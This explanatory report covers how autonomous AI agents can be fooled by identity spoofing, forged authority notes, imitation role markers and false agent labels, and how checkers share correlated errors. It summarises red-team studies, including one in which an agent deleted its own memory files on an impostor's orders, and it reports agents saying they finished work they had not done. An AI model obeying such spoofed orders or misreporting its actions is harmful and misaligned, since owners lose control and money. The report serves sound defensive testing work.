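# Identity spoofing and correlated errors in autonomous AI agents: testing, containment and human oversight

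## Agents, authority and second checks

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions over many steps to reach a goal, using tools and memory. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers questions, an agent can search a mailbox, look up a supplier, edit a database record and prepare a payment, choosing most of these steps as it works. The obvious checks on such a system are the ones companies already use for their staff. Employees act only on instructions from someone authorized to give them, and a colleague reviews important work.

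Identity spoofing, which makes a message or program appear to come from a party that did not send it, can get an agent to carry out a stranger's orders. A second agent reviewing the first one's work may make the same mistake, in which case its approval adds little.

### How an agent works

An agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and writes a reply by predicting one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The model can only produce text, so a conventional program called the harness runs tools for it. To use a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format, giving the tool's name and input. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and passes the longer text back to the model. This repeats until the model marks the task as done or the harness reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

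*Building effective agents*, a developer guide from Claude's maker, Anthropic, describes an agent in much the same way, as a model that uses tools in a loop and gets feedback from its surroundings at each step. The guide separates agents from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the order of the steps in code. This difference matters for security because a misleading email can spoil a step in a workflow but can't add a new one. It can add steps to an agent's work, since the agent chooses each step based on the text it has available, including the email.

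Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, add memory to the definition of an agent. They describe an agent as taking in inputs, planning several steps ahead, calling tools, and updating its state or memory based on the results of its earlier actions. The first language models kept nothing from one interaction to the next.

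In each round, the model receives one stream of text. For an agent that handles invoices, the stream might start with standing instructions from its owner (the person who set it up) and a list of tools, followed by a supplier's email, the text of the attached invoice and the supplier's database record. It might also include a note that the agent saved last week. Labels may separate these parts, but they are also text in the same stream.

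This is the root of prompt injection, in which an agent treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model does. Web developers can prevent a similar attack on databases, SQL injection, by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. David C argues that a language model has no such separation to enforce, because it only ever predicts the next token. Developers can make an attack harder by training a model to give the owner's instructions more weight or by marking the untrusted text, but he thinks it quite possible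 that nobody will ever fully fix the vulnerability. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats prompt injection as part of the structure of these systems and not as a bug awaiting a fix.

Many crude attempts to trick an agent fail, but its design doesn't guarantee that they will. An older term from computer security, the "confused deputy", describes a program tricked into using its privileges by someone who has fewer. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. An agent that can change bank details and reads mail from people who can't is exposed to this kind of trick.

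### Sessions and memory

A session is one continuous run of an agent's work. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes it as a log of everything that happened, which the system only adds to. A long job outgrows the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The harness then has to shorten what the model sees, either by having the model write a summary and continue from that alone, or by dropping old material such as the results of earlier tool calls. The agent can recover what was removed only if the system has stored the full log. Anthropic concedes that it is hard to know in advance which parts later steps will need. For example, a remark that an address has twice asked for bank details may seem unimportant at first but matter a great deal a few hours later.

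An agent loses more context when a new session starts. Anthropic's engineers, quoted by VentureBeat, write that each session "begins with no memory of what came before." Information carries over only if a person or a program saves it to a file and loads that file again. OpenClaw, the open-source agent software that Shapira and colleagues used, keeps the agent's operating instructions and a profile of its user in text files, and adds them to the model's context on every turn. The agent can edit all of these files, including its own instructions.

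Memory can therefore fail in two ways. The agent may lose a suspicion it should have kept. Shapira and colleagues describe an agent that turned an impostor away in one channel, then accepted the same impostor as its owner in a new private channel. The agent may also store something it should not have, such as a stranger's claim that a certain address belongs to the finance director. From then on, it reads that claim alongside its real instructions, with nothing to show that the claim came from a stranger.

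Notes can also be shared between agents. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports on an Anthropic feature named "dreaming", which reviews past sessions and stored memories from several agents so that all of them retain what is most important. Anthropic presents it partly as a way to find recurring mistakes, which seems a reasonable hope, but it could also spread one agent's false belief to the others.

### The invoice agents

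A company might use 200 agents to help pay its suppliers. The agents read supplier mail, change bank details in the supplier records and prepare payments. Each takes 30 actions an hour, so together they take 6,000 an hour, or 48,000 in an eight-hour day. Another agent, the checker, reviews their work before any money leaves. This resembles an arrangement in Anthropic's guide, where one model call produces an answer and another evaluates it. A finance clerk approves large sums but can't review every action, because at 6,000 an hour there would be only 0.6 seconds for each.

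The owner is the person who sets up an agent and may change or revoke its permissions, here a manager in the finance department. A non-owner is anyone else who can send the agent a message, including every supplier, most of the company's staff, and any stranger who has the mailbox's address. An operator is a person or program that carries out actions on a system under someone else's authority, so the clerk and each of the agents are operators.

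An attacker sends an email under the finance director's name, claiming that a packaging supplier has changed banks and that the new account number must be in the system before the afternoon's payments. An agent reads the email and uses a tool to enter the number in the supplier's record. Later, another agent prepares payment for a genuine invoice from that supplier. The checker compares the payment with the supplier's record and finds that they match, because the record now contains the number from the email. The invoice still shows the old account number, but a note in the record attributes the change to the director. If the payment is large enough to need approval, the clerk sees a familiar supplier and a normal amount. The payment goes to the attacker's account.

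On the same day, a different supplier sends a credit note, a document showing that the supplier owes the company money. The supplier's software prints the minus sign after the total, as in "4,800.00-". The agent misses the sign, takes the document for an invoice and prepares a payment of 4,800. The checker reads the same file and makes the same mistake. Because the two agents agree and the amount is too small to go to the clerk, the company pays a supplier that owed it money, even though nobody lied or tried to steal.

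### Who is asking, and what they may ask for

The director's email raises two questions that security specialists keep separate. Authentication establishes who or what is acting, and authorisation establishes what that party may do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes many of the standard definitions in this field, describes authentication as verifying the identity of a user, process or device, often before giving it access to something. NIST's *Glossary* for digital identity defines authorising as deciding to grant access. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft for a NIST project on agents, puts separate questions under authentication, authorisation and a further heading, identification, which concerns how to tell one agent from another.

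A request can pass one test and fail the other. A sales representative who proves who she is and then asks for a competitor's payment terms has passed authentication but should fail authorisation. The director's email is the reverse case. The real finance director may well be entitled to order a change of bank details, even though she isn't the agents' owner, but an agent that checks only her authority hasn't established that she sent the email. If the company's rules require a phone call to the supplier before any account changes, even a genuine email from her should not have been enough.

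The agent had only a name at the top of a message to go on. Anyone can type a name, whereas authentication, as NIST's glossary defines it, requires a party to prove possession and control of something tied to its account, such as a password or a cryptographic device. Shapira and colleagues write, "Displayed identity should not be conflated with verified authority." A careful human clerk might notice that the director never writes like that, and an agent might too, but tone only supports a guess about who sent the message.

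Spoofing and prompt injection often arrive in the same message, so they are easy to confuse, but either can occur without the other. A thief who has broken into a real supplier's computer can add a hidden line to a real invoice, telling the agent to update the bank details. The invoice still comes from the supplier's system under the supplier's name, so proof of its origin would not protect the agent from the hidden line. Conversely, an impostor may write to the agent in the chat channel where its owner normally gives orders. The agent is right to treat messages in that channel as instructions and is mistaken only about who sent them.

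Agents also need their own identities. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post about agents and credentials, warns against the common practice of giving an agent its user's login. If an invoice agent signs in as a clerk and changes a supplier's account, the records will show that the clerk made the change, and nobody can later tell which of the two did it.

### When the checker makes the same mistake

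All of these systems make errors of their own. A model may hallucinate, producing a statement or name without basis and presenting it as fact. For instance, if a scan has blurred one digit of an account number, an agent may fill in a plausible digit and continue as if it had read it. A checker would catch most isolated errors like this, but it is less reliable when errors are correlated, meaning that they occur together more often than they would if each system failed independently.

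Some invented figures show how much depends on this. Suppose that an invoice takes six actions, so that the 200 agents get through 1,000 invoices an hour. Suppose also that an agent misreads one invoice in a hundred, that the checker does too, and that a wrong payment goes out when both misread the same invoice. (That last assumption is a little pessimistic, since two different misreadings would show up as a disagreement.) Write $A$ for a misreading by the agent and $B$ for one by the checker. Then

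$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A)$$

where $P(B \mid A)$ is the chance that the checker misreads an invoice that the agent has already misread. If the errors are independent, this chance is the checker's ordinary one in a hundred. The product is one in ten thousand, and one wrong payment gets through every ten hours. Without a checker there would be ten an hour.

Now suppose that the checker fails on 60 of every hundred invoices that the agent misreads, because both have trouble with the same blurred scans and odd layouts. Six wrong payments an hour get through. The checker's overall error rate can still be one in a hundred, but most of its errors are now on invoices that the agent also misreads. Testing each system separately would show that both are 99 per cent accurate, but not how many of the agent's errors the checker catches.

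Much weaker correlations also do damage. On the usual scale, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that the two agents always fail together, the case above comes to about 0.6. At 0.05, both agents miss about six invoices in ten thousand, six times as many as if their errors were independent. When errors are rare, the product of the two agents' error rates is so small that even a slight tendency to fail together far outweighs it.

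There are ordinary reasons to expect such a tendency. The agent and the checker may run on the same model and follow instructions by the same author, and they open the same file. Language models do share errors. The problem also extends to the other 199 agents. If one of them misses a minus sign printed after the figure, the rest probably will too. The company will then pay out on every credit note from every supplier with that accounting software, rather than make a few unrelated mistakes, and comparing one agent's work with another's will reveal nothing odd.

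### Two sources that are really one

With both the director's email and the credit note, a check relied on two things being separate when they weren't. A company might well miss this connection and send the email to its security team and the credit note to whoever maintains the agents. Looking at the name on a message is a check only if the name comes from somewhere other than the sender, such as a directory that the sender can't edit. The sender of the director's email had typed the name, so the agent was comparing the sender's claim with itself. Similarly, a second agent can check a document by rereading it only if its mistakes have different causes from the first agent's. Both agents' mistakes on the credit note had the same cause, so the company in effect counted one reading twice.

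Either failure can occur without the other, so a fix for one may not fix the other. A false director can fool a single agent that has no checker, and correlated errors can occur without an attacker. Signed email would have stopped the false director, but even with cryptographic proof of who sent every message, a company could still pay the credit note. A checker built on a quite different model might have caught the minus sign, but if it compared payments only with the supplier's record, it would have approved the payment to the thief as readily as the first checker did.

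An attacker can also use both at once. If the agent and the checker run on the same model and both read the incoming mail, then wording that gets past the agent has a good chance of getting past the checker too, and the attacker has to find it only once.

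## Testing whom an agent will obey

Before the company gives its invoice agents access to the supplier records, a tester should try to fool them. The agents' instructions may tell them to obey only their owner, but nothing in a language model enforces this, so the only way to find out whom they obey is to test them. The tester lists every channel through which text reaches an agent and notes what each sender may tell the agent to do. She then sends false claims of authority through each channel, and repeats them in new sessions and after the agent has saved notes to memory. Each time, she records what the agent did as well as what it replied. Mistakes are easy to make at any of these steps, and they usually make the agents look safer than they are.

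### Listing the channels

An owner who wonders how people can give orders to the agents will think first of the chat channel. But anything that adds to the text the model reads could carry an order. For the invoice agents, the list might look like this:

| Channel | Who can put text there | What they may order |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The owner, and the agent if it can edit its own files | The owner: anything within the agent's permissions |
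| Chat channel | The owner, and anyone else who can message the agent | The owner: changes to the task. Others: nothing |
| Supplier mail | Anyone who has the address | Nothing. A supplier may ask for new bank details, which a clerk confirms by phone |
| Attached invoices | Anyone who can send mail | Nothing |
| Notes in supplier records | Clerks and other agents | Nothing |
| Saved memory | The agent, often copying from the mail it has read | Nothing new |
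| Messages from the checker | The checker | Stopping a payment, but not releasing or changing one |

The right-hand column is the company's own decision, and the test can't be scored without it. If nobody has decided whether a purchasing manager may tell an agent to hold a payment, an agent that holds one at her request has neither passed nor failed. Shapira and colleagues argue that current agents have no reliable equivalent of this table. The agents in their study tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, recently or coercively. Some ran file commands for anyone who asked, including people with no connection to the owner, as long as the request didn't look harmful.

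Saved memory needs its own row even though only the agent writes to it, because the notes may include claims from a stranger's email.

### Comparing a false claim with no claim

The simplest false claim is that someone important wants the task done. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on groups of agents, tests this claim on teams of four. It has 50 cases, ten each in finance, healthcare, law, education and news. Each case presents a request that a well-behaved agent should refuse and falsely attributes it to a trusted or senior figure. The study ran the cases on ten models, with the agents organised in several ways. In AutoGen, a framework for building such teams, the attack succeeded in 40 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the model and how the agents were organised.

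The models tested are now old (they included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash), so the rates are a poor guide to current models. The differences between ways of organising the same model are more useful. GPT-4o-mini carried out 78 per cent of the requests when a central agent assigned the work and 98 per cent when the agents took turns in a fixed order, so a company has to test the arrangement it will run.

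It is hard to tell how much of this was due to impersonation. The main results do not include a success rate for the same requests without the false attribution, and these teams also followed many malicious instructions that carried no false name. With the central agent in charge, instructions that the attacker added to the user's request succeeded about 80 per cent of the time, a rate similar to that for impersonation.

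For comparison, a tester should also send each request without the claim of authority, to see what difference the claim makes, and as a genuine order from someone entitled to give it, to check that the agent can carry it out at all.

### A forged order in memory

Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, made the first of these comparisons on a large scale. The agent managed files and consulted its stored notes before acting. One note contained an instruction to preserve a directory. Leong forged another, with an official-looking header and an instruction to delete that directory. The agent's standing instructions didn't forbid deletion. Leong counted the forgery as successful only when the model issued the delete command, which went to a simulated file system.

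Between June and August 2026, the sweep covered 46 endpoints (names under which software can call a model) from six vendors, with at least 150 trials per condition. One endpoint gave no measurement. Leong reached the commercial models through an institution's gateway and couldn't confirm which version of each model was tested.

When the order to delete had an official header, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro issued the command in every trial. Without the header, their rates were 0, 36 and 62 per cent. The claim of authority therefore accounts for all of GPT-4.1-mini's failures but only 38 percentage points of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, since that model usually deleted the directory even when an ordinary note told it to. A tester who saw only the results with the header would conclude that all three models had the same weakness.

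Results varied widely between vendors. In more than 2,400 trials with explicit claims of authority, Anthropic's models never issued the command, while the forged header raised the rate at which OpenAI's o4-mini issued it by 88 percentage points. Newer models tended to resist better than older ones from the same vendor.

Choosing a vendor on this basis would still be a mistake. In October, Leong gave ten of the endpoints a different note, in which a colleague with no stated rank casually asked for the deletion and gave a harmless reason. All ten complied, each in 71 to 150 of 150 trials, including two Claude models that had never obeyed a forged order. This version did not prohibit the deletion, so complying broke no rule, but the result suggests that the two Claude models had been reacting to suspicious language rather than checking who was asking. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also carried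 out the deletion in 69.3 per cent of trials when given a differently constructed message.

Another comparison tested whether a false claim of permission affects an agent more than a plausible reason does. This time the standing instructions allowed the agent only to read files, and the user asked for a deletion in every trial. When a note claimed that the agent's permissions had been temporarily raised, the agent made the deletion in 53 of 150 trials, 50 of which used GPT-4.1-mini. It made no deletions when a note of the same length gave an operational reason, or when there was no note. For the invoice agents, an equivalent test would compare an email claiming that someone has waived the phone call with one that only explains why the supplier changed banks.

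Genuine orders matter because an agent that does nothing passes every test of this kind. In one message format, Gemini 3 Flash Preview obeyed none of the forged orders, but it also carried out none of 50 deletions that it was entitled to make. In another part of the study, GPT-5.5 had a perfect record over 500 trials until Leong found that every call had returned an error, which the software had logged as a failure to delete. (It kept its perfect record when Leong ran the trials again, but nobody could have known that from the first log.)

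### Text that passes for the user's

Some attacks imitate the form of a message from someone with authority, without explicitly claiming that authority. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) studies what it calls role spoofing, in which a model mistakes text in a tool's output, such as an email or a web page, for a message from its user.

The tokens a model reads include a reliable sign of who is speaking, which ought to make identity spoofing impossible or nearly so, but nothing forces the model to rely on it. When software turns a conversation into tokens, it starts each message with a special marker, followed by a role such as user, assistant or tool. If an outsider types the marker's characters, the software turns them into ordinary tokens instead. The model can therefore identify the speaker by looking back to the last real marker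 and reading the role after it. Edelman and colleagues point out that a network with two layers could do this.

Their explanation is that training rarely gives the model a reason to. In ordinary conversations, short instructions usually come from users and blocks of structured data from tools, so a model can do well by judging from content. It can also do well by looking for anything that resembles the start of a message. These habits give the same answers as the correct rule until an attacker makes them differ.

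Edelman and colleagues asked models whether a given snippet in a conversation had come from a tool, testing separately whether the models relied on its content or its formatting. Misleading content hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but imitation formatting did. GPT-5.4 was more prone to being fooled by content. An attacker who imitates both doesn't need to know which one a model relies on.

Training a model against one kind of imitation seems to do little against the other. Edelman and colleagues trained a very small model from scratch and found that it at first attended to the content of nearby messages. After training on attacks with misleading content, it attended to the formatting instead, but did not learn to tell real markers from imitations. They then trained two copies of a full-sized model, Qwen3.5-27B, each against one kind of imitation. Each copy resisted new examples of the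 kind it had seen and improved little or not at all on the other. A vendor's figures for resistance to familiar injections may therefore be a poor guide to resistance to role spoofing.

To measure the full attack, they used AgentDojo, an existing set of simulated workplaces for testing prompt injection. Some of its tasks are so obviously malicious that a model may refuse them even when the real user asks. So Edelman and colleagues measured how often each model carried out the tasks for the user and compared this with how often it carried them out when the request was hidden in a tool's output:

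| Model | User asks | Request hidden in tool output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

Four of the six models treated the hidden request almost as if the user had made it. Claude Opus 5's absolute rates were low because it tended to refuse these tasks no matter who asked. When Edelman and colleagues used harmless tasks instead, in settings that included bank accounts and email, the attack succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5 per cent). That includes Claude Opus 5, even though Leong's forged notes had not worked on Anthropic's models. Changing a supplier's bank details is a routine task for an invoice agent, so the results on harmless tasks are probably the better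 guide here.

These figures come from a setting that favored the attacker, who could insert any text unaltered into the tool's output. A real mail tool might remove or rewrite some of the imitation formatting. The tester should therefore send her messages through the company's own mail system instead of pasting them into the model's input.

Asking the model who sent each passage is a good way to detect the attack unless the attacker expects the question. When the attacker did, asking exposed only a quarter of the attacks on Qwen3.5-27B and almost none on Gemma 4 31B. Edelman and colleagues had more success with a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict which role the model has assigned to each token. Software can compare that prediction with the token's true role and treat any mismatch as a warning. The probe separated clean conversations from attacked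 ones almost perfectly, including on kinds of attack that it hadn't seen in training. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't see its internal activity, so it would need the vendor to run the probe. The probe also can't detect an injected instruction that the model doesn't mistake for the user's.

### False names between agents

Agents take advice from other agents, and they may choose whom to ask by name. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a benchmark called TrustFork. In each task, an agent called the orchestrator has a job to do but can't touch the files, so it hands the work to some of four subagents. One subagent has a private risky goal, such as ignoring the danger in a malicious add-on, while the other three are on the user's side. In most versions, the orchestrator sees a label for each subagent, which can be false.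 The label gives the subagent's model, whether it is a top or a cheaper model, or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's family of models. Mao and colleagues ran 1,890 tasks on 16 combinations of orchestrator and harness, producing 27,826 valid runs.

Reversing the family labels raised the share of tasks in which the orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's answer from 25.9 to 74.6 per cent. The share of tasks in which that answer determined the action rose less, from 18.1 to 25.3 per cent. The second measure matters more to a company worried about its payments.

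Even that rise may not be due to the label alone, because the tasks with truthful labels and those with reversed ones may also use different subagent models. Each scenario has 63 tasks, which is also the number of ways to combine the benchmark's seven kinds of labelling, three risky goals and three rules about how many subagents to consult. Each combination therefore seems to have only one set of subagent models. In the examples that Mao and colleagues describe in detail, that set changes with the label.

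Disagreement among the subagents was a limited safeguard. When another subagent contradicted the risky answer, the orchestrator still acted on that answer in an average of 72.0 per cent of cases across the 16 systems, and the lowest rate for any system was 48 per cent. A language model judged the runs, but it agreed with human experts on 92.7 per cent of a sample of 96.

Mao and colleagues also tested some remedies on one orchestrator, Minimax-M3. Hiding the labels helped most consistently, improving 20 of 24 measurements. Proving to the orchestrator that the labels were genuine increased the harm left at the end under all three harnesses, though in one only from 16.7 to 16.9 on a scale of 100. They attribute this to proof making a name more persuasive without making the advice any better. Signed identities can establish who is speaking, but a company still has to decide how much to trust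 that speaker. If one of its agents coordinates the others, a tester can give that agent the same advice under different names and see whether its decision changes.

### Trying again in a new session

An agent's refusal may last only until the conversation ends. In the clearest example so far, from the study by Shapira and colleagues, an agent turned away an impostor and later accepted the same impostor.

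The study took place in February 2026. Six agents ran continuously, each on its own virtual machine, where it could run any command. Each had an email account and access to Discord, a chat platform. As a first exercise, the agents emailed greetings to members of the lab. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to break them in any way they could think of.

The agent, Ash, ran on Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights are public. A researcher who wasn't its owner kept asking it for sensitive information about other people. Ash refused and said such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. A Discord account keeps the same user ID when its display name changes, so Ash noticed the discrepancy and refused again.

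Next, the researcher opened a private channel with Ash under the same false name. There, Ash couldn't see the earlier conversation or the suspicions it had raised in it. It judged from the name and tone that it was talking to its owner and began to prepare a shutdown when told to. On the impostor's orders, it deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings, character and records of the people it dealt with. It also accepted a new name and administrator.

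Ash's check in the first channel depended on comparison with earlier messages, and Ash had none in the new channel. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent user ID into the standing instructions, so that the agent can check against it in every session. This would help on Discord, but an email address or a name on an invoice is a less dependable identifier.

This is one demonstration on one agent, so it doesn't provide a failure rate. In the web version of their study, Shapira and colleagues say they were trying only to establish that serious failures exist, not to estimate how often agents fail. The security advice for OpenClaw, the software they used, warns against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent's channels, and they acknowledge ignoring it. A company could follow that advice for its chat channel, but not easily for supplier mail, because the invoice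 agents exist to read what outsiders send.

Other agents in the study resisted manipulation, sometimes for good reasons. The attempt closest to the invoice example involved Jarvis, which also ran on Kimi K2.5. A non-owner told Jarvis that a bank account number in a stored email was wrong and urged it to edit the file directly in the mail server's storage, which Jarvis could access. Jarvis refused through several rounds of argument, although it had earlier given the same person emails containing sensitive information. Another agent refused to send an email with a forged sender address, even when the researcher described the task as a harmless exercise.

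A researcher posing as Andy, the owner of two agents on Claude Opus 4.6 named Doug and Mira, emailed them to say that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by messaging the supposedly stolen Discord account and took the reassuring reply as proof. A thief in control of the account would have sent the same reply. Each agent then treated the other's agreement as further support. A tester who recorded only whether the agents rejected the claim would have passed both, so testers should also run the opposite case, in which someone else really does control the owner's usual account.

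Agents running the same model can also respond differently to the same request, so one agent's refusal is weak evidence that another will refuse, even if both run the same model. When a researcher separately asked two such agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file, Doug refused and Mira did it. Doug later warned Mira about the request, and they agreed on a stricter policy.

The tester should make each attempt on the invoice agents in at least three situations. The first is the conversation where the agent has already refused, and the second is a new session that starts without that conversation. In the third, she makes a false claim of authority, gives the agent the chance to save notes, ends the session, and makes the request in the next one without repeating the claim. If the agent now obeys, it has kept the false claim in its memory.

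### Recording what the agent did

An agent's reply is poor evidence of its actions. Some of the agents that Shapira and colleagues studied reported finishing work they hadn't done. Kavathekar and colleagues describe an agent that flagged a request to delete all quiz records as possibly malicious and then deleted them.

Automatic scoring of replies can also go wrong. In the first version of the paper, Leong counted a response as detecting the forged order if it contained certain key phrases. By this measure, GPT-4.1-mini recognised the forgery in 98.7 per cent of trials and obeyed it in 99.3 per cent, which suggested that the model was knowingly obeying forged orders. Leong later repeated the experiment, kept the full responses and had two other models read them. At most one response in 150 called the order forged. The rest generally said there was no sign of forgery, which the search for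 key phrases had counted as detection. Leong has withdrawn the original interpretation. The corrected version comes without data or code, so other researchers can't yet check the new figures either.

The measured success rate of a false order depends on which commands are counted. In another experiment, Leong tried 50 wordings of a false order on 29 endpoints, which gave 14,294 valid trials. Under the rule fixed in advance, a trial was a success only if the model's command named the protected directory, and the average rate was 1.21 per cent. But none of the wordings named a directory, so the models had to choose one, and they mostly chose the folder that contained the protected directory. On a real computer, deleting that folder would normally delete everything in it. When Leong counted those commands as well, the rate rose to 12.9 per cent. Counting every deletion, whatever its target,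 gave 20.2 per cent.

The 12.9 per cent rule seems the better measure because it counts the loss that the preservation note was meant to prevent, although Leong chose it after seeing the data, which is usually a reason for suspicion. The agent's replies would not have helped to measure that loss. In 62.1 per cent of the trials that targeted the containing folder and that both judging models scored, the agent reported a deletion and also said or implied that the protected directory was safe.

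The company should therefore write down the harm before the test, in terms of money rather than commands. An agent could misdirect a payment by changing the supplier's account number, creating a second supplier with a similar name, or leaving a note that another agent will act on. The tester should check the database and the payment queue for all of these. She will need copies of the agents connected to a simulated bank, because some of the attacks will probably work.

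### How many trials are enough

Suppose that the tester makes $n$ independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95 per cent bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 attempts, the bound is about 1 per cent. The agents may be much safer than that, but the test hasn't shown it.

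One per cent sounds low until an attacker tries more than once. The chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

which for $p = 0.01$ and $k = 100$ comes to 63 per cent. A stranger can send a hundred emails in a morning, and only one of them has to work. To keep the attacker's chance over a hundred attempts below 5 per cent, the true rate would have to be about 0.05 per cent. Showing that would take roughly 5,800 independent attempts without a single success.

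All of this assumes that the trials are independent. Sending the same message 300 times is closer to one trial than to 300, because the model's response depends mostly on the text it receives. Some settings make the model give nearly the same reply every time. Repeats show how much the response varies by chance, but not how the model would respond to messages the tester didn't think of.

In one of Leong's experiments, each model received 50 wordings ten times each. GPT-4o-mini obeyed in 10 of its 500 trials, all with the same wording, which worked every time. A tester who had picked any of the other 49 could have repeated it many times without seeing the model obey.

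Statisticians describe this clustering with a number called the intraclass correlation, written $\rho$. It is 0 if repeats of one wording are no more alike than trials of different wordings, and 1 if they always come out the same. With $m$ repeats of each wording, $n$ trials carry about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the experiment with 29 endpoints, Leong found a correlation of 0.97. With ten repeats per wording, 500 trials were then worth about 51, hardly more than trying each wording once.

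The same problem affects one of Leong's results. Two models each received claims at five increasing levels of authority, 30 times per level, and none of the 300 trials succeeded. If these had been independent trials of a single system, the upper bound on the success rate would be 1 per cent. But there were only ten combinations of model and level. If each level had one wording and its repeats always gave the same outcome, the evidence amounts to ten trials, and the bound is 26 per cent. The right bound is probably between the two. The result is still encouraging, but much less so than 300 independent trials would be.

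Testing new wordings is therefore better than repeating old ones, and the wordings should come from more than one source. In one of Leong's comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini obeyed false orders 28.8 per cent of the time when GPT-5.1 had written them and 5.6 per cent of the time when Claude Sonnet 5 had, with the same message format. A single author, human or machine, tends to reuse the same approaches and may miss others that work.

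For the invoice agents, testing 300 wordings in each combination of the seven channels and three situations would take 6,300 trials. At six actions a trial, 200 test copies working at the agents' usual pace would finish in less than a working day. Testers should look more closely at the wording of any message that succeeds, because a low average success rate can hide a message that works every time.

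The result applies only to the system tested. When Leong changed the format to end the conversation with a user message, GPT-4.1-mini's rate fell from 28.8 to 5.2 per cent, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rose from 19.2 to 54.8 per cent. GPT-5.5 never obeyed the forged note in the original sweep, but in October it obeyed a shorter one, placed elsewhere in the conversation, in all 150 trials. The company should repeat the test whenever the vendor updates the model or someone changes the agents' instructions, tools or message format.

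Clustering also helps the attacker. In the experiment where only one wording worked on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini obeyed 24 per cent of the time on average, but 29 of the 50 wordings never worked and 12 worked at least half the time. An attacker who tried five of the 50 at random would have a 76 per cent chance of including at least one of those 12, and could then stop searching.

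## Measuring whether agents make the same mistakes

A checker protects the company only to the extent that it catches the errors the company's agents make. To find out how many it catches, the company has to run the agents and the checker on the same cases and compare their errors case by case.

### Why raw agreement misleads

Suppose that the agent and the checker each sort the same 100 invoices into four expense accounts, and that each gets 90 right. Their results might overlap like this:

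| | Checker right | Checker wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent right | 85 | 5 |
| Agent wrong | 5 | 5 |

On three of the five invoices that both get wrong, they pick the same wrong account. They therefore agree on 88 invoices out of 100, but two systems with unrelated errors would agree almost as often. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two independent models that are each 90 per cent accurate will agree on at least 81 per cent of questions, because both are right that often (0.9 × 0.9). Agreement rises with accuracy whether or not the errors are related.

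The accuracy figures are no better as a guide. If each system gets 90 answers right out of 100, the two could share all ten of their errors or none of them. The checker would catch only the errors they don't share, so it could catch anywhere from none to all ten.

### Four measures of shared error

One simple measure is how often the two systems give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In the example, this is three out of five cases, or 60 per cent. If each system picked at random from the three wrong accounts, they would match a third of the time.

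That figure leaves out how often both are wrong in the first place. The correlation between their error records, written $\phi$ (phi), takes this into account. Mark each invoice 1 if a system gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. If the agent errs on a share $p_A$ of the invoices, the checker on a share $p_B$, and both on a share $p_{AB}$, then

$$\phi = \frac{p_{AB} - p_A\,p_B}{\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}}$$

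In the example, $\phi$ is (0.05 − 0.01) / 0.09, or 0.44, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means the two always fail together.

When both have the same error rate $p$, rearranging the formula gives the share of cases that both get wrong:

$$p_{AB} = p^2 + \phi\,p(1-p)$$

If two checkers each miss 5 per cent of bad payments and fail independently, both will miss 0.25 per cent, or two or three in every 1,000. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports an average error correlation ($\phi$) of 0.391 among nine models. With that correlation, both checkers would miss 0.0025 + 0.391 × 0.0475, or 2.1 per cent, which is about 21 in every 1,000. Kohli's figure comes from a language task, so it only illustrates how a moderate correlation would affect payment checks.

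When error rates differ, $\phi$ can be low even if the overlap is as large as possible. If the agent errs on 10 per cent of invoices and the checker on 1 per cent, and all of the checker's errors are on invoices the agent also gets wrong, $\phi$ is only 0.30. The number of joint errors is therefore worth reporting as well.

The measure that Goel and colleagues propose starts from raw agreement and removes the part that accuracy alone would produce. In its simplest form, for questions with $m$ options and two models with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$, the agreement expected by chance is

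$$c_{exp} = a_1 a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{m-1}$$

and the similarity is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

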